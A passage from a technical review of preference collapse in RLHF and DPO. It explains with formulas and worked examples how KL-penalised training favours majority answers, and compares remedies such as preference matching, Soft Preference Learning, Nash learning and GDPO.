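This shift is hard to detect from the loss. When the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the average loss falls only about 3%, from 0.693 to 0.673, while A's share of the answers rises from 50% to 98.3%.

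Reversed pairs have opposite margins, so even the proportional policy in the table's first row has a minority margin of −0.405. We therefore can't tell from the negative margins that Yao and colleagues report for minority pairs whether minority answers became rarer than the minority's share of the population. Their pairs are also not all exact reversals. They drew the rejected answers at random from the other stances, so the majority and minority margins can move somewhat independently. Counting the stances in the model's answers is a more direct test.

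### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They first consider training with no penalty. If 51% of people prefer A to B and the reward model is accurate, A scores slightly higher than B. The policy then maximises average reward by giving A every time, even though 49% of people prefer B.

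The penalty prevents this, but the optimum can still come very close to it, for example when β is small. Xiao and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.1, any answer preferred by more than 70% of people gets over 99% of the probability. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the formula shows that a little over 61% is enough.

The other is a lopsided reference model, which they treat as the main problem because it persists even when β is 1 and the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the reference gives it only 1% of the time. The best policy gives A 1.5% of the time with β at 1, and 37% with β at 0.1. If the reference never gave A, the policy would never give it at any β, so this kind of collapse can eliminate a majority view as easily as a minority one.

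Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are, using two small ones based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Each model generated two answers to every prompt in a set of assistant conversations. The researchers then divided the model's probability for the first answer by the sum of its probabilities for both. The results clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were spread much more evenly.

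They were unsure of the cause but suggested that it might be the length of the text. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. If each additional token has a probability of one half, ten more tokens make an answer about a thousand times less probable.

This evidence concerns individual texts rather than opinions. A model can express a critical view of the EU's climate policy in many ways, and the probability of the view is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Each critical reply could be a thousand times less probable than a short favourable one, even if critical replies together made up half the output. If every wording of a view earned the same reward, the optimum would depend only on the view's total probability under the reference, not on how that probability was divided among texts. The experiment therefore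 shows that the reference term can dominate a comparison between two texts, but it is much weaker evidence that reference models neglect minority opinions.

### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Slocum and colleagues name the KL penalty, because it does two jobs with one weight. The penalty splits into two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

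The first term rewards entropy, which keeps the answers spread out. The second rewards answers that are probable under the reference model. The model being trained will give answers in proportion to the population's preferences only if the entropy term has a weight of 1, but a β of 0.1 gives it a tenth of that. Raising β to 1 would fix the entropy term and would also strengthen the second term. The proposed remedy is to weight the two terms separately.

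The penalty restrains the policy from moving towards the majority answer, but too weakly at the usual settings. With a 51/49 split and an even reference, the best policy gives the majority answer 51% of the time when the penalty weight β is 1, 60% when it is 0.1, 98% when it is 0.01, and 100% with no penalty.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the tendency of a model to produce only a few of the possible outputs. This sounds like the opposite of what Slocum and colleagues found, but the proof is compatible with all their findings. It correctly shows that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and that probability can be as low as one in a million.

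Xiao and colleagues blame the use of a reference model. They argue that replacing KL with another f-divergence would not help, because the reference would still multiply into the result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, think the choice matters a great deal. They study reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where training often makes a model better on a single attempt but worse when it gets several. The two positions can be reconciled, because Xiao and colleagues' standard is that the proportions match a population, and a different divergence could preserve more kinds of solution without meeting that standard.

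GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a broader account in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at ICLR 2026. They treat training as an attempt to match a target distribution, which is the exact solution given earlier, and show that the gradient of the penalised objective is the gradient of the KL divergence from the policy to that target. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target. If the target puts nearly all its probability on one answer, successful training produces a policy that does the same.

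The ratio between any two answers in the target makes the problem easy to see:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

With β at 0.001, one of the low settings that GX-Chen and colleagues discuss, a reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect on the odds as a gap of 1 when β is 0.1. If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and β has no effect on the ratio. If a population were split evenly between A and B, the optimised model would therefore keep a reference model's 80 to 20 preference for A, however small β became. GX-Chen and colleagues also find that reversing the direction of the KL penalty, which many researchers expect to protect diversity, still tends to produce concentrated target distributions under common settings.

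Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the maximisation of expected reward itself. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and climbs the average reward in tiny steps, with no penalty. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, then

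$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The equation multiplies each outcome's update by its probability, because a policy learns more about outcomes it produces more often. Suppose two good outcomes have a reward of 1 and start at 40% and 20%, while a bad one has a reward of 0 and starts at 40%. Both good outcomes gain as the bad one declines, but the more common one gains faster. By the time the bad outcome has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at 88% and 11%. The ratio between them has grown from two to one to eight to one, although they are equally good.

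An experiment on a grid shows a similar pattern. Two end points had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and seven to the other. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and added an entropy bonus. The policy found both end points early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths almost 100% of the time. Choosing a path at random would have led there 83% of the time.

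Their claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal goes too far, because if all outcomes have exactly the same reward, every $a_i$ is zero and the probabilities do not change. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a related theorem for tasks with right and wrong answers. Once a policy gives only correct answers, the objective has the same value however the policy divides its probability among them, so the division depends on the path that training took.

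The equation also leaves out the KL penalty. With it, an answer's effective reward is $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This falls as the answer becomes more common, which eventually stops the feedback. If the reference policy had the same starting proportions as the example above, the optimum would keep the two good outcomes at two to one. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse, but they regard it as needing careful tuning. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (November 2026), which builds on their account, also notes that developers often moderate the behaviour with KL penalties or by stopping training early.

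DPO tests this explanation because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. The policy does not generate answers during training, so the updates in the two-answer case are not multiplied by the policy's own probability. The optimum is still the same 98.3%. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe may speed up or worsen collapse in RLHF, but it is not needed to explain the majority's advantage under DPO.

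For the penalised objective, the remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Slocum and colleagues focus on the factor $1/\beta$ in the ratio formula, Xiao and colleagues on the reference term, and GX-Chen and colleagues on the whole expression. On any of these accounts, a better optimiser should bring the policy closer to the same skewed target. None of them attributes the concentration to poor data or a badly fitted reward model, although either could add further errors.

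### Why trained models may miss the optimum

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real runs can stop well short of it. A smaller β moves the end point further away. With a 60/40 split and a reference model that favours neither response, the log-odds of A have to rise by 0.4 when β is 1, by 4 when it is 0.1 and by 40 when it is 0.01. The gradient is proportional to β, so it shrinks too. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, reaching a given fraction of the best margin takes a hundred times as long with β at 0.1 as with β at 1. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, reduce this to roughly ten times as long.

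In the simplest case, stopping early can produce roughly the right proportions. If three questions have splits of 60/40, 80/20 and 90/10, the reference is 50/50 on each and β is 0.1, stopping plain gradient descent when the second question reaches 80% leaves the first at 61% and the third at 86%. This depends on the 50/50 reference. If the reference had already given the majority answer on the first question 60% of the time, the same amount of training would have taken it to 70%. More generally, Xiao and colleagues, who believed that OpenAI used early stopping, point out that it reduces the bias without removing it, because the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

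In their own RLHF runs, changing β had only a modest effect. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 lowered the entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers from 1.05 to 0.92 and barely changed that of OPT-1.3B's (1.84 and 1.85). The prompts were general requests to an assistant, and the entropy reflects wording as well as opinion, so these figures don't rule out a large shift in views. But they are a reason for caution about assuming that a trained model has reached the full tenth-power effect.

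With a separate reward model, the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. Xiao and colleagues point out that a β other than 1 could therefore correct for a badly calibrated reward model. The percentages in the table apply to RLHF only if the reward differences equal the population's log-odds.

Sparse labels can push a model towards certainty. Many datasets contain only one judgement on each pair, so the observed share in favour of the chosen answer is 100%, and the formula for the best margin gives infinity. A model that memorised such data would become nearly certain on every prompt, including those where the judgement came from a minority. The model's tendency to treat similar prompts alike and the limited length of training prevent this.

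Treating prompts and answers alike also has a drawback. The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each answer freely. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when it can't. DPO then finds the closest fit the policy can achieve, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

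The smallest example from Gopalan and colleagues has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so 73% of people prefer the second answer to the first. The policy has one adjustable parameter, set up so that raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. If most comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO mainly learns that the first is better than the third, and it raises the first answer's probability. The trained policy then favours the first answer over the second, and its average reward is lower than before training, even with unlimited, error-free data. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for large values of β, where the policy stays close to the reference. The example shows that DPO can reverse a majority preference, but not how often this happens in language models, which have billions of parameters instead of one.

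## Changing the objective so that minority answers survive

Under the standard objective, how often a model expresses a view depends on the reference model and on the population's odds raised to the power 1/β. Preference matching and Soft Preference Learning change the penalty so that, under certain conditions, the best policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy can omit a minority answer altogether.

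### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues started from the policy they wanted and worked back to the penalty. They call a policy *preference matching* if

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y'))}.$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to many answers. If the reward model is right, the formula gives the share of people who would pick $y$ from the full list. For two answers with a 60/40 split, the reward gap is 0.405 and the formula returns 60% for the more popular answer.

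They then looked for a term that depends only on an answer's own probability and that, when added to the reward, makes this policy the best one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero leads to a differential equation with the solution $-\log\pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. The constants do not affect which policy is best, and the average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy. The objective is therefore the average reward plus the entropy, with a weight of exactly 1. A line of algebra shows why it works:

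$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \log\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y')) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the preference-matching policy. The sum does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. The reference model does not appear, so its leanings cannot affect the result.

The guarantee depends on how well the reward model fits the population's preferences. In the earlier example of three replies about EU climate policy, where no set of scores fits the population, reply C would still make up 12% of the answers even though nobody ranks it first.

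The formula also applies to texts rather than opinions, so an opinion can gain probability by having more wordings. Suppose opinion A has one wording and opinion B has ten, and 60% of people prefer A to any wording of B. A then gets 13% of the probability, and the ten wordings of B together get 87%. Yao and colleagues' method, GDPO, tries to avoid this by predicting the opinion before writing the answer.

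### Excluding meaningless text

The plain version of preference matching produced poor text. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about each next token as a number of equally likely choices. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2343.56 after preference matching and about 7 after standard RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 after preference matching and 5.48 after standard RLHF.

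They suspect the cause is the number of possible texts. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. The formula gives each of them some probability, so a single sensible answer would need a reward about 108 points higher than theirs to equal their combined probability. The reward model may also score such texts inaccurately, because it learned from real answers.

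Their repair, *conditional preference matching*, uses the reference model to decide which texts are sensible. The term added to the reward becomes

$$\begin{cases} -\log\pi(y\mid x) & \text{if } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge t,\\[2pt] -\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Above the threshold, the answers keep the reward model's proportions relative to one another. Below it, the ordinary KL penalty applies and suppresses texts that the reference model finds improbable.

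This brings back some dependence on the reference model. With two answers, a 60/40 preference for A and a threshold of 0.1, A passes if the reference gives it 10% of the time, and the best policy then gives it 60% of the time. If the reference gives A 9% of the time, A fails and the best policy gives it only 12% of the time. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe this test of naturalness as somewhat arbitrary.

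The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three complete answers to a prompt can have a probability of 0.3 or more, and a long answer almost never does, so the experiments probably applied the threshold to individual tokens. The theorem is about whole answers, so it would not directly cover a token-level threshold.

### What the preference matching divergence measures

To compare the methods, Xiao and colleagues defined the *preference matching divergence*. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and divided the trained model's probability for each by the sum of both. They also divided the exponential of each answer's reward by the sum of the two exponentials. They then computed the KL divergence of the model's split from the reward model's and averaged it over the prompts. A value of zero means that the two splits match on every test prompt. The measure reflects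 people's actual preferences only indirectly, through the reward model.

The team trained both models on HH-RLHF with conditional preference matching and with standard RLHF. The table gives the best result from the three thresholds.

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
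| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

Xiao and colleagues' headline results are reductions from 2.23 to 1.57 and from 1.16 to 0.68, at different values of β. The theory requires β to be 1. For other values, they divided the rewards by β and treated the result as the target, arguing that the original rewards may be badly calibrated. If the original rewards were well calibrated, however, the target at β = 0.1 would itself turn a 60/40 split into 98/2, so the 41% reduction (1.16 to 0.68) is not clear evidence that minority answers survived.

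The remaining divergences are also large. A model would score 1.57 if it always put all its probability on an answer to which the reward model gave 21%, and 2.23 if the reward model gave that answer 11%.

For Llama-2-7B with β at 1, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although an entropy term should have made the answers more varied. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold focused the model on text to which the reference model already gave high probability. The change in length may explain part of the improvement, because two texts of very different lengths usually have very different probabilities, and that gap shrinks if nearly all answers are about 250 tokens long.

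### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but give its two roles separate weights. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here α rewards varied answers, and β rewards answers that the reference model finds probable. (This α has nothing to do with the familiarity bias in the second section.) Setting α equal to β gives the standard objective. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives plain preference matching. As with DPO, developers can train on preference pairs without a reward model, using the loss

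$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the best policy has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The table shows how often this policy gives A when 60% of people prefer it.

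| α | β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 20% | Reference gives A 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98.3% | 93.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 97.6% | 91.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 88.4% | 79.2% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 60.0% | 56.6% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as recovering proportional representation. Exact proportionality also requires either a reference model that gives each answer equal probability or a β of zero, though at β = 0.1 the reference shifts the result by a few points at most. With more than two answers, the same formula holds for the share of people who like each answer best only if preferences follow the Plackett–Luce model.

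Keeping the policy less close to the reference model makes clumsy or meaningless text much more likely. Suppose two texts have equal rewards, but the reference model assigns one of them a probability a million times lower. With α and β both at 0.1, the best policy keeps that ratio. If α is raised to 1 while β stays at 0.1, that text becomes only four times less probable than the other.

### Temperature for tokens and for whole answers

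Developers can already make a trained model's answers more varied by increasing the sampling temperature, $T$. At each step they raise the next-token probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescale them to add up to one, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. SPL's best policy is the best DPO policy with the probabilities of whole answers raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled in the same way, so Slocum and colleagues call $\alpha/\beta$ a *global temperature*.

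Token-level and global temperature can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a model starts its answer with "mostly" 60% of the time and "hardly" 40%. After "mostly", it uses one standard phrase half the time and otherwise one of 50 rare phrases, each with a probability of 1%. After "hardly", it uses one of two phrases, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The most probable complete answer is "mostly" with the standard phrase, at 30%, just ahead of "hardly" with the more likely phrase, at 28%. A token-level temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to 7% and 27%, because the 50 rare phrases take most of the probability after "mostly". A global temperature of 2 narrows the gap between the two answers but keeps their order.

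Keeping the order does not guarantee fluent text, since a huge number of improbable texts can add up to a large share of the total probability. SPL's fluency in practice may come partly from its training, which uses pairs of ordinary answers to make limited changes to an already fluent model.

### Experiments with Mistral-7B

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β at 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They generated 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature on all nine pairs, and on six it also beat DPO combined with sampling methods that discard improbable tokens. The quality of SPL's answers still fell as the global temperature rose, but they never became mostly nonsensical, while DPO's did at token-level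 temperatures above about 1.5.

They also tested whether variety helps with mathematics. A different version of Mistral-7B, trained on a broad set of preference pairs, made 128 attempts at each problem. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at least one attempt succeeded for 48.75% of problems with DPO, 54.07% with DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.1, and 58.34% with SPL at a global temperature of 1.1. On a single attempt, DPO was slightly ahead, with 1.43% against SPL's 1.24%. DPO was also ahead on the medium problems after 128 attempts, with 85.30% against 81.14%. When they added min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top choice, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard problems from MATH, a more difficult set.

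A slight increase in global temperature can thus help a model find a rare solution while hardly changing the balance of opinions. At a global temperature of 1.1 (the row with α = 0.11 in the table), a view held by 60% of people still gets 97.6% of the answers.

On multiple-choice questions with known answers, DPO made the model's probabilities less reliable as estimates of how often it was right. SPL made them more reliable than before preference training, with similar accuracy. The test closest to measuring opinions used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Each model wrote 32 replies to every statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated their agreement on a four-point scale. SPL at a global temperature of 2 and DPO at a token-level temperature of 1.4 produced similar spreads, both wider than ordinary DPO's. But GPT-4o-mini rated one largely unreadable DPO reply as strong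 agreement, so some of that spread may be noise. The test also didn't compare the replies with survey data, so it doesn't show whether the wider spread was more representative.

### How much majority weighting label noise justifies

Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at settings between the standard objective and full proportionality. They suggest noisy labels could be one reason, because giving the majority extra weight removes some of the labelling mistakes.

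The argument supports only mild sharpening when much of the disagreement is real. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are random, so that A wins 82% of the comparisons. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, an α of 0.69 restores the true 90%. If 60% of people prefer A, with the same label noise, A wins 58% of the comparisons and the right α is 0.80, while an α of 0.2 would make the model give A 83% of the time. No single value suits both questions, and developers rarely know how many of their labels are mistakes.

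The loss of quality could also have a cause other than noise. At high global temperatures the reference model has less influence on fluency, which would lower quality even if every label were correct.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model compares answers instead of scoring each one separately, it can represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

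Two policies then play a game in which each writes an answer and receives the probability that a person prefers it to the other's. Training looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In one practical version, the policy competes against a blend of its current and initial selves, and reinforcement learning uses the predicted preferences as rewards. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge, so their experiments do not show how it treats opinions.

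For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no KL penalty, the equilibrium is a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over the answers that no other distribution beats on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the voting rule that selects it to Kreweras and credit Fishburn with developing it.

In the example of three replies, A beats B and C by 55% to 45%. An opponent that always gives A beats any policy that sometimes gives B or C, because it ties when both give A and wins 55% of the other comparisons. The only equilibrium is therefore to give A every time, although 45% of people rank A last. Whenever one answer beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, however narrow the majorities.

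*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation of this effect. Two-fifths of a population ranked R over G over B, and three-fifths ranked B over R over G. RLHF chose R almost every time because R had the highest Borda score. A method based on maximal lotteries chose B almost every time, which served the majority better, but the two-fifths who ranked R first lost their preferred answer.

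Nash learning does remove one source of arbitrariness. In the three-reply example, the Borda winner changes from A to B when C makes up more than 10% of the candidates, while the maximal lottery selects A whatever C's share. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the lottery either, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

The Nash policy mixes its answers when the majorities form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, 35% prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, and 35% prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. RLHF without a penalty gives $y_1$ every time, while the Nash policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 35% of the time each and $y_3$ 30%. Munos and colleagues regard the mixture as better aligned with the diversity of preferences. But the probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities in the cycle and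 only roughly match the shares of people. The 35% who favour $y_3$ get it 30% of the time, while the 30% who favour $y_2$ get it 35% of the time.

With a KL penalty, a minority answer can survive even without a preference cycle. For two answers, solving the game shows that training shifts the log-odds from the reference by $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. With an even reference and β at 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 73/27, compared with 98/2 under DPO. With β at 0.01, the model gives the majority answer more than 99.99% of the time. With β at 0.25, the result is nearly proportional for splits close to even, so 60% stays at about 60% and 80% becomes 77%, but this depends on the choice of β and is not an aim of the method.

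### Distortion and average satisfaction

The best-known guarantee for Nash learning concerns average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that a person chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$. A larger η makes choices follow utilities more reliably. (They write β for this quantity, which is not the penalty weight.) They define a method's *distortion* as

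$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the satisfaction they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons say little about how strongly people feel. Suppose η is 5, and 20% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The comparisons split almost exactly evenly. But A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08, so choosing B would lose 60% of the possible satisfaction. When each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

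$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.53 when it is 5.

Nash learning achieves this bound with any reference model and any limit on the KL divergence. The proof uses the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Two straight lines bound the curved function σ over the relevant range, so this win rate limits how far the Nash policy's average utility can fall below the highest. The bound is the ratio of the lines' slopes.

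For large η, the distortion of RLHF without a KL limit is at least about η, twice the Nash figure. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives. The fitted scores then depend mainly on those comparisons and can put the other two answers in the wrong order. DPO has the same distortion because it has the same ideal solution. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, which is closer to how InstructGPT's developers collected their data.

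Gölz and colleagues call high average satisfaction a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment, but it can conflict with proportional representation. Suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other 40% get the reverse. Always giving A produces an average utility of 0.6, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time produces only $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. If the population is evenly split, every policy scores 0.5, so distortion, which is based on average utility, cannot distinguish a model that represents both groups from one that ignores half the population.

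A distortion guarantee for the whole population also doesn't limit the distortion for any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to policies that take a user's group memberships as input. Their method achieves the same bound for every group named in advance, even when groups overlap, as long as there are enough comparisons from each. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

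In the 60/40 example, such a policy could give A to those who value A and B to those who value B, raising average utility from 0.6 to 1. If members of both groups asked the question at the same rate, the answers across all conversations would match the population's split, although each user would see only their own group's favourite. This depends on group membership predicting what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when membership provides no information about preferences, no method can improve on the original worst-case bound.

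## Predicting a belief before writing the answer

A model trained with Yao and colleagues' Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) first predicts a view and then generates an answer that expresses it. Preference matching, Soft Preference Learning and Nash learning adjust the probabilities of whole answers. GDPO instead trains the probability of each view directly, and uses preference pairs only to teach the model how to express each view.

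### A belief token and then the text

Yao and colleagues define a belief as the degree to which someone agrees with a stance. In their survey experiments, every output contains a belief token, then a short description and the reply. There are six tokens, numbered 0 to 5, most of which stand for rising levels of agreement. On the question about the European Union and climate change, the description for token 4 is "somewhat good job" and the description for token 1 is "very bad job".

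The probability of an answer $y$ is then a sum over the set of beliefs $\mathcal{B}$:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}} p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid b,x).$$

Here $p_\theta(b\mid x)$ is the probability that the model picks belief $b$, and $p_\theta(y\mid b,x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ after picking $b$. Under preference matching, an opinion with ten wordings could gain probability relative to an opinion with one, but with this factorisation the ten wordings share the probability of their belief.

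The system preserves the proportions only if it draws the belief at random. A developer who chose the most probable belief would get "somewhat good job" every time, however accurate the model's belief probabilities were.

### The two losses

Each training example contains a prompt, a target belief distribution $p^*$ and a set of answers, one for each belief. The calibration loss trains the belief:

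$$\ell_{\mathrm{cal}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_0\mid x)\,\|\,p^*\big) - \log p_\theta(b\mid x),$$

where $b_0$ is the belief token and $b$ is the token together with its description. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's token probabilities equal the target shares, such as 56% for "somewhat good job" and 8% for "very bad job". The other term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, which also teaches the model to write the description.

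If the beliefs in the examples occur in the target proportions, both terms of the loss are lowest at the same point. But Yao and colleagues also allow developers to set the target by hand for fairness. If the examples split 80/20 and a developer sets a target of 50/50, the combined loss is lowest when the model picks the majority belief about 65% of the time. To reach 50/50, the developer would have to rebalance the examples as well.

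The preference loss trains the text:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pref}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_{b_c}(y_c) - s_{b_c}(y_r)]\big), \qquad s_b(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid b,x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid b,x)}.$$

This is the DPO loss, except that the chosen answer's belief $b_c$ comes before both answers. The loss therefore compares two answers that follow the same belief and doesn't compare beliefs. Yao and colleagues also show how to replace DPO with KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. The calibration term adds little training time. One pass through the data with GPT-2 Large took 15.5 minutes, compared with 13.3 for DPO.

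### Why opposed pairs stop competing

Suppose 60% of people hold belief A and 40% hold belief B, and one text expresses each belief. Ordinary DPO fits a single margin to both groups' pairs, and that margin settles at 0.405.

GDPO has two margins. Let $m_A$ be the margin of text A over text B after belief A, and $m_B$ the margin of text B over text A after belief B. The average preference loss is

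$$-0.6\log\sigma(m_A) - 0.4\log\sigma(m_B).$$

Each group's pairs now affect only that group's margin, and both margins can keep rising as long as training continues. The developer needs this because a text should nearly always express the belief that precedes it. The same behaviour would be a fault in a model of how the population is split.

Suppose both margins reach 0.405, β is 0.1, and the reference model was equally likely to write either text after either belief. The text then matches its belief 98.3% of the time. If the model picks the beliefs in the right proportions, text A makes up $0.6\times0.983+0.4\times0.017$ of the answers, or 59.7%. Under DPO, the same margin raised A's share of all answers to 98.3%. The exponent $1/\beta$ still applies, but it now strengthens the link between belief and text.

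A real network separates beliefs from texts less cleanly, because the same parameters produce both. Group size also matters to some extent. If 8% of people hold a belief, they supply about 8% of the pairs, so the model has fewer examples of how to express it.

### Labels and population shares

GDPO needs a belief label for every answer and, for every prompt, the share of the population that holds each belief. Survey data can supply both. Yao and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues assembled, and had GPT-3.5 write a reply for each answer option. In their other experiment, on film reviews, they used the star rating as the belief.

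When the shares come from counts, a small sample can miss minority views. If 13 people answer a prompt, a view that 10% of the population holds will be missing from the sample about a quarter of the time, and the target will then give it a share of zero.

Ordinary preference data rarely include belief labels, and adding them would not be enough to recover the share of people who hold each belief. Yao and colleagues drew the chosen belief in each pair from the survey distribution, so counting the chosen beliefs gives the right proportions. Annotators normally choose between two answers that someone else has selected. If a person who thinks the EU has done a very bad job has to choose between "very good" and "somewhat bad", they will pick "somewhat bad" and be counted as a mild critic.

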